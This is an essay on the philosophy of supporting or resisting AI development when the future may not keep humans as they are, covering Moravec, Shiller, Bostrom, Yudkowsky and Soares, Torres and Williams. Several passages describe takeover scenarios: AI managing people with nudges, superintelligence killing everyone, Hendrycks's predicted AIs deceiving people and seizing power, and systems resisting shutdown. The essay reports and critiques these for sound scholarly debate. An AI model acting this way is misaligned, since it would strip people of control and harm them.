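# Supporting or resisting AI development when the future may not keep human beings as they are

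## The two questions and the four positions they allow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do work that takes thought when people do it. Most writing about AI covers what these machines can do for people alive today. A smaller literature, dating back at least to the 1980s, is about what happens to humanity if the machines keep improving until they greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers call such AI superintelligence.

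This literature addresses two questions. The first is whether people should resist the development of AI. The second is whether the future must keep human beings in roughly their present body, mind and way of life, called here the human form. In public argument, people often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. They accuse someone who calls for a halt to AI research of clinging to her species, and they assume that someone who thinks humans need not last forever wants AI development to speed up.

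Someone who believes the human form need not last can still consistently resist AI. They may think that the AI now being built would leave nothing worth having in our place, that people alive today would lose too much, or that waiting would give a better result. Similarly, someone who wants human beings to continue much as they are has a reason to resist AI only if AI threatens that and resistance would help. If they expect AI to cure diseases and remain a tool, the same wish gives them a reason to build it.

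### Four positions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supported the development of AI and accepted the end of the human form. In a 1995 exchange for *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, the writer Charles Platt suggested to him that hyperintelligent machines would bring about our demise. Moravec answered that he did not consider it a demise, because the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents' generation.

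People can also support AI development while favoring preservation, the view that human beings much like us should go on existing and keep charge of their future. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, wants far more technology and wants humanity to stay "at the top of the food chain". He proposes AI for particular fields such as medicine, with limits on its autonomy. His support is conditional, since he puts avoiding harm before acceleration and says that people should reject a technology that does not advance human civilization. He also admits that nobody he has met can say how to guarantee control over a system designed to keep getting smarter.

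Newcomers are most surprised by the position that resists AI development but accepts that human beings may not stay as they are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast that superintelligence built on the current path would kill everyone, and they want humanity to back off from building it for the foreseeable future. Yet in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, they say that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", look forward to humanity "transforming itself", and call a civilization locked forever into 21st-century values "outright dystopian". They object to the machines now in prospect as successors to humanity because those machines might not be conscious, are unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds, and are likely to use a head start to shut out every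 other civilization.

The philosopher Émile Torres resists AI and wants to preserve humanity. Torres wrote *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) for readers who want to "combat" the industry's push to build what Torres calls digital gods. It compares the hope of radically re-engineering humanity to the aims of 20th-century eugenicists. The earlier neo-Luddites, who took their name from the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, mostly held the same position. They feared that humans would be biologically engineered or replaced by computers, though AI was only one of many technologies they opposed.

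| | The human form may pass | Human beings should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI development | Moravec: robots continue humanity as children do | Suleyman: superintelligence, but only in people's service |
| Resist AI development | Yudkowsky and Soares: stop now, build worthy minds later | Torres: oppose both the machines and the re-engineering of humans |

Torres would object to the left-hand column. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) counts Yudkowsky as a "pro-extinctionist" along with people who would let machines displace us, on the ground that unmodified humans would soon die out in a world run by posthumans. (Posthumans are beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far outside the present human range.) But Yudkowsky and Soares do not share that prediction. They write of humans or their descendants living beside alien civilizations. Even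 a reader who thinks this hope is futile can classify them separately from people who do not hold it.

### Three routes away from present humanity

In transformation, existing people and their descendants change into something no longer human in form. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how the law might handle this. People on Earth may improve their bodies within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants to go further, for instance by converting to a robot body, must renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it the vote, a subsidized income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough for a homestead there. Moravec calls these ex-humans "Exes". He adds that the electorate might even allow a person to be copied, so that one copy leaves and the other, modified to prefer staying, remains on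 Earth.

In replacement, separately built AI systems take humanity's place and humans die out. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), as quoted on the site organism.earth, describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The turning point comes when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture then passes from one generation of machines to the next and no longer depends on human biology.

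Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted these two routes in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his guess that humans will either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

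The border between the routes is not always clear. Moravec wrote that humanity will have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. Torres distinguishes the two by descent. In transformation our own lineage changes, while in replacement newly made beings displace it like an invasive species on an island. A robot that inherits human culture but no human being's mind is a replacement by that test, even if, like Moravec, we compare it to a child. But the comparison does give us a reason to question why the difference should matter so much, since parents do not survive in their children either.

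In a handover, humans survive, but AI systems take the decisions that steer society. Moravec's picture of the world around 2050 is a good example, though he presents it as pleasant. Fully automated companies produce everything, people live on the taxes, and human voters write the laws that engineers build into the companies' software. To win customers, the companies also develop ever more accurate models of human psychology, and they come to manage people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". Nobody has died or changed form, and the voters keep formal control, but it is hard to say how much other control they keep. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, calls this danger disempowerment and distinguishes it from replacement.

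One route can lead into another. Moravec argues that, in the long run, an entity in space that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten and its materials reused. He thinks this may become routine for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before converting.

### What it means to accept such a future

People can accept a future without the human form to several degrees, which are often confused. A person may only predict such a future, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they say that superintelligence on the present course will kill everyone, which they regard as a catastrophe. A person may also permit it, holding that nobody has a duty to prevent it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method that trains software by reward), comes close to this view in a remark quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares. He imagines AIs that take over and kill us all, asks whether it is "so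 bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life, and calls it rather arrogant to think that our form should live for ever.

To welcome the change is to want it. Torres recounts a June 2025 *New York Times* interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated at length, said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. By his own account, he welcomes transformation but not replacement. The strongest form of this position holds that the change is morally required. Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who in Vox defines AI successionists as people who think that AI may become our moral superior, and that it is therefore wrong to restrain the machines or even to align them with human values (make them pursue human aims). On this view, we should hand over the world even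 if we go extinct.

Public remarks often leave both the strength and the route open. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, but Musk did not say whether humans would survive.

The dispute over the stronger forms is partly about what makes one future better than another. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, while on an impersonal view it can be better because it contains more value, whoever enjoys it. Suppose that eight billion people die, and that eighty billion machine minds then live lives as good as those people would have had. An impersonal view that simply adds up value ranks this above the survival of the eight billion. A person-affecting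 view counts the loss to the eight billion and no gain to offset it, because the machine minds would have missed nothing if nobody had made them. Transformation is easier to defend than replacement on a person-affecting view, provided that the transformed being is still the same person and is better off.

A critic of the impersonal view, interviewed on ZNetwork, objects that it makes people matter for the sake of value, when it should be the other way around. But the person-affecting view doesn't necessarily favor preserving humanity either. On that view, there might be nothing to regret if the last generation of humans freely chose to have no children and lived well to the end. Yudkowsky and Soares don't choose between the two concerns. They care both about people now alive and about how the far future goes for minds of every kind, and they argue that backing off from AI development serves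 both.

### What it means to resist

Resistance also comes in degrees. The mildest is personal refusal, which binds only the person who refuses. Moravec had this in mind when he told *Wired* that people will either buy their housecleaning robot or not. People can also accept the machine but bargain over how it is used, as when workers agree to new software in return for job guarantees. Regulation binds every developer but lets development go on. Some people who build AI support it, including Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, who says regulation is "not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Asianet Newsable.

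A pause halts some AI development for a time or until stated conditions are met, whereas a ban has no built-in end. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson, asks for several of these measures at once. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it calls for safety tests before release (regulation), a halt to the race to superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support (a pause), and a prohibition on systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown (a ban on one kind of design). Sabotage, the destruction of machines or of the means to make them, is at the far end of the scale. Ted Kaczynski went further and attacked people, killing three with bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995 in the name of opposition to modern technology.

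People dispute whether a pause on superintelligence counts as "neo-Luddite", partly because the word is usually an insult. Some have embraced it, including the American writer Chellis Glendinning, who tried to reclaim it in a 1990 manifesto that proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies along with genetic engineering. A pause on superintelligence seems different from that programme. Neo-Luddites typically invoke the precautionary principle, which forbids a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that principle and describe themselves as technophiles and ardent fans of most technology. They object only to superintelligence, and they want it to be built eventually.

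Still, if neo-Luddite resistance includes organised opposition to the further development of a single technology, it includes people who would stop superintelligence for the foreseeable future, for as long as the stop lasts. A pause whose conditions nobody can meet is a ban in practice. The neo-Luddite label therefore seems fair for campaigners who would keep the halt whatever researchers learned, but not for those who can name what would end it. In either case, we can't infer from the label whether they want the human form to last.

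### Why the question presses in late 2026

In 1993 Moravec expected robots with human-class reasoning between 2030 and 2040. That period is now close, and what was once a matter for forecasters is now one for companies designing products. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team whose stated goal was superintelligence. By September 2026 he was openly disagreeing with Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, over what such systems should be. Asianet Newsable reports that he objects to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which leaves open whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count. He argues that training on that uncertainty could teach a model to act as if it had rights and make it harder to shut down, and he does not want a "silicon species" that competes with us. Truthdig describes what is expected to follow once AI can build better AI, with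 each system designing a smarter one until there is an "intelligence explosion". If that happened quickly, people would have little time to decide what they wanted the machines to be once it had begun.

### What could count as evidence

Arguments about what people ought to do have both moral and factual premises, and different evidence bears on each, so measurement alone cannot settle them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for stopping, for example, assumes that killing everyone who stands in the way of a vision is monstrous, and that a varied future is better than a uniform one. Philosophical argument can test these moral judgements by following out their consequences and looking for cases in which they fail. Their argument also makes the factual assumptions that an early superintelligence would care little for other minds, that more time would bring better understanding, and that humanity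 would get no second try. If the first of these turned out to be false, someone with exactly their values might want to go ahead.

We can calculate how large a reduction in risk would justify a delay, given the harm to people who might have lived longer or better with AI's help, but we have to get the probabilities from elsewhere. Past attempts to stop machines are some evidence of whether a halt could hold, though none of those machines could design its own successor. If surveys found a large majority against replacing human beings, that would not prove replacement wrong, but anyone who meant to bring it about would need to explain what gave them the right. The conduct of the people who make these arguments helps us judge whether to trust them with the decision, but is hardly evidence of whether they are correct.

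## Philosophical arguments that the human form need not last

Writers who accept a future without the human form usually rely on one of four arguments: that intelligent machines would be our descendants, that such machines could live better than we do, that there is nothing special about humans as they are now, or that a long series of harmless changes must itself be harmless. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can reject one and accept another.

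### Machines as descendants

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) distinguishes two kinds of heredity: genes, which pass to children through DNA, and culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. For most of history culture needed human brains to hold it, but Moravec thinks this is ending. Our brains evolved for the skills and memories of a stone-age life and cannot hold what people have learned in the last ten thousand years, so more and more essential work already happens outside human bodies and minds.

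Moravec's next premise is that our cultural inheritance matters more to us than our genetic one. In passages from *Mind Children* on organism.earth, he observes that our genes usually survive us in our children and relatives, while much of what we have painfully learned dies with us. Machines that carried on our culture would save what biological reproduction loses. Moravec then treats whatever carries on our inheritance as our offspring, and parents do not count it as a defeat when their offspring outdo them. He admits that our DNA will be "out of a job", but this loss is not ours if we are mainly our minds and our culture.

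The argument is weakest where it moves from causing something to being its ancestor. People also cause antibiotic resistance, and nobody regards a resistant bacterium as an heir. Moravec (1998) partly fills this gap in *Robot*, describing intelligent machines as children of our minds because they will grow from us, learn our skills, and "share our goals and values". The claim therefore holds only if machines meet these conditions. A machine that had learned physics and poetry from us but cared about nothing we care about would fail the last one.

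The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* argues that we have no grounds to expect love, curiosity or compassion from machines. These are human characteristics, and any guess about the motives of our successors once humanity has gone is a projection of our own biology. The essay compares us with a large-eyed lemur among our distant ancestors, which could not have imagined a good human life and would react to our world with fear and confusion. The comparison partly supports Moravec, because it shows that descendants can differ enormously from their ancestors. We descend from that animal, and hardly anyone wishes that evolution had stopped with it, even though it would have disliked our cities. But the comparison also counts against the idea that descent guarantees a good outcome by the ancestors' standards.

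How heirs come into their property also matters. Many legal systems bar a killer from inheriting from the victim, even when the killer is the victim's child. If machines took over by killing people, calling them our children would not make the takeover a bequest. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes a gentler future, in which taxes on robot companies fund a long and comfortable retirement for the human race, and the retirement age gradually falls towards birth. The robots would have no vote, and Moravec thinks there should be few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since a designer can make a robot that enjoys the role. This is hard to reconcile with regarding them as our children, because parents who kept their children in bondage and trained them to like it would not be treating them as heirs. His plan to build human law into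 the robots' software also implies that machines will not pick up our values just by growing up among us, and that somebody has to put those values in.

A new species differs from a new generation in another way. When children take over from their parents, the family goes on, but in a replacement, machines take the place of the children people would otherwise have had. The philosopher John Danaher's version of the idea avoids this problem. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning. His first reason is based on a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. This is a reason to have artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and it applies only if the artificial ones are like us.

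Some people in the AI industry think of the machine as a continuation of themselves rather than as their child. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where, in one guest's paraphrase, the host said those present were the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. But a working upload would be a way of surviving rather than reproducing, and showing that it works requires a theory of what makes someone the same person. Moravec, quoted in The New Atlantis, holds that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, and "the rest is jelly".

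### Better lives from the same resources

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives no weight to ancestry. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues from how well artificial beings could live. His premises are these:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, consciousness included.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
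3. If we can make the lives of future generations much better, and the cost to us is small by comparison, we ought to do it, even if different individuals will then exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and those that now support human lives could support better artificial ones.

He concludes that once we can design such beings, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests instead that people could raise artificial children in place of biological ones, or that each generation could be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether this is a strict obligation, and calls it only "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

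Most of the philosophical argument defends the third premise. Shiller derives it from a less controversial principle, that we should not benefit ourselves if doing so reduces the well-being of future generations by far more than we gain. Suppose we keep warming the climate for economic gain. Most of the people who later suffer from it would not have existed under another policy, because large policies affect who has children with whom, and when. So the policy does not make those people worse off than they would have been, yet most of us think it is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because we would be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we have the same kind of reason to choose a future with more well-being than humans could have.

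Someone could instead condemn the climate policy because they think everyone who comes to exist has a claim to a decent life, and that it is wrong to create people whose claims we know will go unmet. A being who is never created has no claims, so on this view we must not leave our successors a ruined planet, but we owe nothing to machines that would have flourished if we had built them. Shiller answers that nearly every large policy harms some future people and helps others, so we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted. That is a good reason to give benefits some weight, but it is less clear that they deserve enough weight to justify ending a species.

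To see what the argument depends on, suppose that the Earth yields 1,000 units of resources a year. Each year, a human being needs 10 units and has 6 points of well-being, while an artificial being needs 5 units and has 9 points.

| Use of the 1,000 units | Number of beings | Total well-being a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 600 |
| Artificial beings only | 200 | 1,800 |
| One tenth for humans, the rest for artificial beings | 10 and 180 | 1,680 |
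| Artificial beings only, but no happier than humans | 200 | 1,200 |

Replacing humans with the artificial population triples the total. If each of the last 100 humans lost a point a year for 80 years out of sadness at being the last, together they would lose 8,000 points, which the artificial population would make up in less than seven years.

In the bottom row nobody lives better than a human does, but the total still doubles because artificial beings need less. Shiller asks for lives that are significantly better as well as less resource-intensive, but anyone who simply adds up well-being would have to prefer even this row to humanity. In the third row, keeping a few humans lowers the total by less than 7 per cent from the maximum, and Shiller concedes that we might keep a token number in small communities for diversity's sake. If the stock of resources were larger, at 100,000 units, keeping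 all 100 humans would lower the total by less than 1 per cent. In Moravec's forecast, production moves out into the solar system and the Earth becomes a nature preserve, so people would have little reason to make room for artificial beings.

Shiller thinks improving human beings would be harder than creating artificial creatures from scratch, since evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair. He adds that improved humans would still need food and space. Some people object that hardship gives life its depth, but he replies that designers could include whatever hardships do a creature good, and even gambling problems if we wanted them.

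A more serious objection is that his premises would also justify replacing some humans with others. Suppose one human population needs 10 units and has 6 points a head, as before, and another needs 8 units and has 8 points a head. The same 1,000 units would support 125 people of the second kind, with a total of 1,000 points instead of 600. If the first population could die out comfortably over a few generations, the third premise implies that it would be good if it did. Most people find this repellent, and governments in the last century ran coercive eugenics programmes on similar reasoning. The premises also apply to other animals, and Shiller says in a footnote that it is "about as plausible" that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures.

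Shiller could reply that he forbids coercion, and that differences in well-being between human groups come mostly from poverty, illness and injustice, which we can remedy with less sacrifice. He could add that telling a people to die out would humiliate them, so the sacrifice would not be small. These replies are reasonable for most real cases, but humiliation would also count against telling all of humanity to disappear. The replies also make the wrongness of replacing a people depend on how much is sacrificed. Someone who thinks it wrong to wish a people away even if its members would not mind has to reject the third premise, and Shiller's argument for replacing humanity fails without it.

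Shiller suspects that attachment to our own species is a bias like favouring one's own sex or race, a comparison that the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected. But Shiller allows that a sceptic may read his paper as a reductio, a proof that premises leading to such a conclusion cannot all be true. The second premise is the easiest to doubt at present. Suleyman admits that people in his own field cannot guarantee control over a self-improving system, so they can hardly promise that it will be kind.

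### Dignity without human ancestry

People might be free to become better beings even if nobody has a duty to make way for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends that freedom against writers he calls bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to modify human nature. One of them, Leon Kass, warned that technical mastery over our nature would turn man into a "contented cow". Another, Francis Fukuyama, feared that if we stopped believing in a special human quality, some people would lose the equal status that liberal democracy depends on.

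In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He argues that neither depends on a being's pedigree. Posthumans could gain moral status without humans losing it, just as Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. Posthumans might also have more excellence than we do. Bostrom disagrees with Kass's appeal to Huxley's *Brave New World* because the rulers in that novel deliberately stunt people's minds, whereas he wants to see them enhanced.

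Bostrom's main illustration is a hunter-gatherer who sees how we live. We read, vote, drive cars and buy our food in supermarkets, and we might already look posthuman to such a person, yet we have kept our dignity. But nearly all of these changes are in culture or surroundings, and a hunter-gatherer's baby who grew up in a modern city would do all the same things. The example is good evidence that creatures with our bodies and minds can live in very different ways without losing their dignity, but weaker evidence about what happens when the bodies and minds change. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* also complains that he does not confront passages by Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher of dignity, that warn against a posthuman world.

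Some bioconservatives also predict war between humans and posthumans. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already enslave the shortest 10 percent, but that laws and institutions prevent this. He does not rely on that reply for superintelligence, which might be able to take over the planet by itself. He writes that the programmer of such a system should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative.

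### Whether humans are at their best as they are

Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred the service they had, and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred the service they had, and only 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable service. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each group happened to have the service that suited it.

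Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias lies behind much opposition to changing human beings, and they propose a test for it. The test applies to anything that can go up or down. People who think raising it would be bad must also consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think lowering it would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. Few levels can be, so they should explain why we happen to be at one that is.

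We have to apply the test separately to each quantity that "keep humans as they are" covers, such as healthy lifespan and intelligence. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but also said it would not favour rolling back the average lifespan. By the test, the Council should then explain why the present length is about right, but Bostrom and Ord say it dropped the subject. Similarly, people who object to raising intelligence would not want children to eat lead paint, which lowers it.

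An objector might say that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord reply that we no longer live in the conditions in which our minds evolved. To the objection that change is risky, they reply that the results might also be much better than anyone expects. A third objection is that making better people does nothing for people who already exist. Bostrom and Ord answer that existing people can become cleverer too, though they admit that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person.

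The best explanation is that the losses in getting to a better state can outweigh the gains. Bostrom and Ord accept that such transition costs sometimes justify staying put. If everyone became four inches taller, we would need new clothes, buildings and vehicles, with no obvious gain. For cognitive enhancement, they think the transition costs are modest and come only once, while the benefits are permanent. That is persuasive for a small rise in intelligence, but replacement is different. If humans die out, the loss is permanent as well, whereas a humanity that waits can still change later. So a person can refuse replacement and pass the test without claiming that present-day humans are ideal.

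Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, deals with transition costs. Suppose a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely we should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people become cleverer than they ever were. Nobody would put the poison back. We would then be accepting an enhancement that many of us would have refused if someone had simply offered it, along with whatever upheaval it brings.

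Neither test works for the human form as a whole. Intelligence can go up or down, but becoming a machine has no obvious opposite for an objector to consider. In a note, Bostrom and Ord concede that the first test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise and that they miss one way of meeting its burden of proof.

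Some opponents of technology easily pass the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord allow that Michael Sandel's objection to genetic enhancement may pass, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over what their children are like than they have now. The same goes for a neo-Luddite like Glendinning, who wanted to dismantle existing technologies. People like her may be wrong, but they are not simply attached to the status quo.

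### Adding up small changes

In another note, Bostrom and Ord extend the poison story. One poison after another enters the water, people take a new therapy each time, and each poison later fades. By the end, average intelligence is far above today's. Bostrom and Ord ask at what point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

The general argument has two premises: human life as it is now is acceptable, and a slight improvement on any acceptable stage is also acceptable. Enough of these steps lead to beings far outside the human range, without anyone having done anything wrong on the way.

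Moravec used gradual change to argue that a person could survive the move into a machine. According to the encyclopedia article *Hans P. Moravec*, he imagined replacing the neurons in a conscious brain one by one with electronic substitutes that behave the same way, and concluded that the consciousness would pass smoothly into the computer. Even if he was right, the argument applies only to a machine that does exactly what the brain did. Moravec also thought that a mind hoping for immortality must constantly adapt from the inside, and after enough adaptation, the original person might be gone anyway.

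The second premise of the general argument is the doubtful one, because small losses add up. Suppose that each of 100 improvements weakens people's attachment to their children by 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the loss at any single step, and the benefit might well outweigh it. But only about 37 per cent of the attachment would be left after all 100. Similarly, if each step carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster from which nobody can recover, the chance of getting through all 100 is about 37 per cent. A sensible person might accept any one of those risks for a large benefit and still refuse the whole series.

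The people judging each step would also have minds altered by the earlier steps. If their attachment to children had faded, their regret at losing it would have faded too. The satisfaction of the people at the end of the series would therefore be weak evidence in its favour.

An objector should say what the series of steps as a whole would lose, or give some principle for stopping. They need not name the step that goes too far, since heaps of sand exist even though we can't say which grain makes a heap. An essay in The New Atlantis on the "rhetoric of extinction" suggests a stopping principle. People who argue for enhancement usually begin with illness and disability, and so assume a norm of health. Michael Chorost, a writer who went deaf, was delighted when a cochlear implant brought his hearing closer to normal, and he didn't lament being unable to hear what dogs and whales hear. The norm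 that makes the implant welcome could also be a reason to refuse anything beyond that norm. The poison story is awkward for this principle, because in it a therapy becomes an enhancement without anyone doing anything further. Still, someone who holds the principle can say that we may keep an advantage gained this way without having to seek more.

Both sides compare large gradual changes to growing up. Bostrom and Ord note that children change profoundly as they mature, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them. An article in The New Atlantis points out that adults remember nothing of being babies, so if my machine successor were as different from me as I am from the baby I was, it would hardly feel like the same person. Both observations seem right. Profound change need not harm anyone, but we approve of growing up largely because we know what adults are like, and we don't know what posthumans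 would be like.

### The appeal to evolution

Moravec describes the arrival of thinking machines as an evolutionary race that our DNA will lose. This is a prediction that selection will favour machines over humans. To claim that the winners deserve to win is to add a value judgement, that whatever selection favours is good. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable would support only the prediction.

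Several defenders of posthumans reject the judgement that what evolution favours is good. Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution selects for the spread of genes, and that a capacity for rape, plunder and cruelty might well have helped spread them. Bostrom writes that if Mother Nature had been a real parent, she would have been in jail for child abuse and murder. Shiller's case for replacing us depends on evolution having shaped us for survival and not for well-being, so he can hardly recommend our successors because evolution prefers them. Moravec himself, in the passages on organism.earth, says that we have acquired partial sight and can now guide a process that used to be blind. If so, we can also guide it away from our own extinction. The New Atlantis recalls Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants think machines may be the next stage of evolution and destroy most of their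 machines.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts much of the prediction but treats it as a warning. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection can operate on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads, and that this will include AI systems. Competing companies and armed forces will tend to keep the systems that help them win. Hendrycks expects these systems to take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He also argues that species that treat other species selfishly usually have an advantage over those that treat them altruistically, so he expects our successors to be worse the more natural selection shapes them. He wants to counteract this selection through the motives designers give AI, limits on what it can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

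Hendrycks's prediction may be too gloomy. Breeders used selection to turn wolves into dogs, which are mostly gentle with people. What selection produces depends on who chooses and under what pressure, and Hendrycks fears that competitors in a race would fall behind if they chose gentleness. Even if they wouldn't, the traits that help a machine spread need not be the ones that make its existence worth having.

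### Which futures the arguments support, and how fast

The table shows the most that each argument would establish if it succeeded. The reversal test and Bostrom's defence of dignity have separate rows because they support different attitudes.

| Argument | Route | Attitude to that route |
|---|---|---|
| Mind children | Replacement | Welcoming it, provided the machines share our values |
| Better lives from the same resources | Voluntary replacement over generations | Close to requiring it |
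| Posthuman dignity | Transformation | Permitting it |
| Reversal test | Transformation by modest steps | Welcoming it |
| Gradual change | Transformation, and possibly handover | Permitting it |

Handover appears only in the last row. People can give up control gradually, letting machines take over one kind of decision after another, with a good reason each time. The objection about accumulating losses applies here as well, since machines may end up running society without anyone ever choosing that.

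None of the four arguments by itself implies that anyone should build AI quickly. Moravec's applies to machines that share our values, and Shiller's to beings whose lives would be significantly better than ours. Neither gives us reason to think that the systems now in development will meet its condition, or that building them faster would make this more likely. Bostrom places the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch a superintelligence. Gradual change is easiest to defend when people have time to examine the results of each step before taking the next.

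Bostrom and Ord come closest to calling for speed, though their remark is about human intelligence. They suggest that cleverer people might cope better with pandemics and with dangers that nobody yet understands, so reducing overall risk could be a strong reason to develop ways of enhancing our intelligence as soon as possible. The same reasoning would favour building AI quickly only if AI reduced overall risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence on the present path to kill everyone. An accelerationist who starts from any of these arguments therefore also needs the premise that waiting would do more harm than good.

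## Philosophical arguments for keeping human beings

Rejecting the arguments for letting the human form go does not in itself give us a reason to keep it, but philosophers have offered several. Bernard Williams, G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler explain why we might want human beings to go on existing, which counts mainly against replacing them. Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas and Nicholas Agar object mainly to transformation, because they worry about what would happen to people whom technology had redesigned. Most of these philosophers were not writing about AI, and an argument against one kind of machine may not apply to others.

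### Williams and the benevolent aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams considers whether it is a prejudice to care more about human beings simply because they are human. He first rejects the idea that humans matter to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so humans can be neither important nor unimportant from it. In his view, people who conclude from the size of the galaxy that their lives are trivial are judging themselves by a standard that doesn't exist. But human beings do matter to human beings. If we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without asking what else is true of them.

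Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer want a better reason for favoring humans than "they're human", and suggest self-awareness or rationality. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we value them, then we also value being human, and the critic's position is no better supported. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the critic has reintroduced the idea of cosmic importance. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that nobody needs a cosmic order to see that pain is bad, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whatever we care about. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that if such reasons exist, one might be a reason to care about humanity. That seems right, but it means neither side has the stronger case.

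Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens arrive on Earth. If they want to destroy us, he sees no difficulty in our defending ourselves. In the harder case, they are kind and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Human beings would divide into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators would appeal to moral principles they share with the aliens, and if those principles override local attachments, the collaborators are right.

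He next supposes that the aliens, as benevolent and far-sighted as before, study our history and conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are removed. Williams claims that the collaborators might agree, not that they would have to, or that such aliens would have to reach this conclusion. If the collaborators felt reluctant, he argues, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" If the aliens were superintelligent machines, the earlier case, in which they manage us, would be a handover, and this one would be a replacement.

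Williams thinks the resisters need no further justification, because loyalty to one's own group is an ethical idea that people already understand and act on. Basque separatists appeal to it, and so would people who rallied to defend humanity. We rarely notice our loyalty to our species because no other creature on Earth can argue for its own. Anyone who demands a deeper justification wants approval from a source outside human life, and Williams denies that such a source exists. He accepts that such loyalty can be criticized, and he mentions the lies and violence that often go with it.

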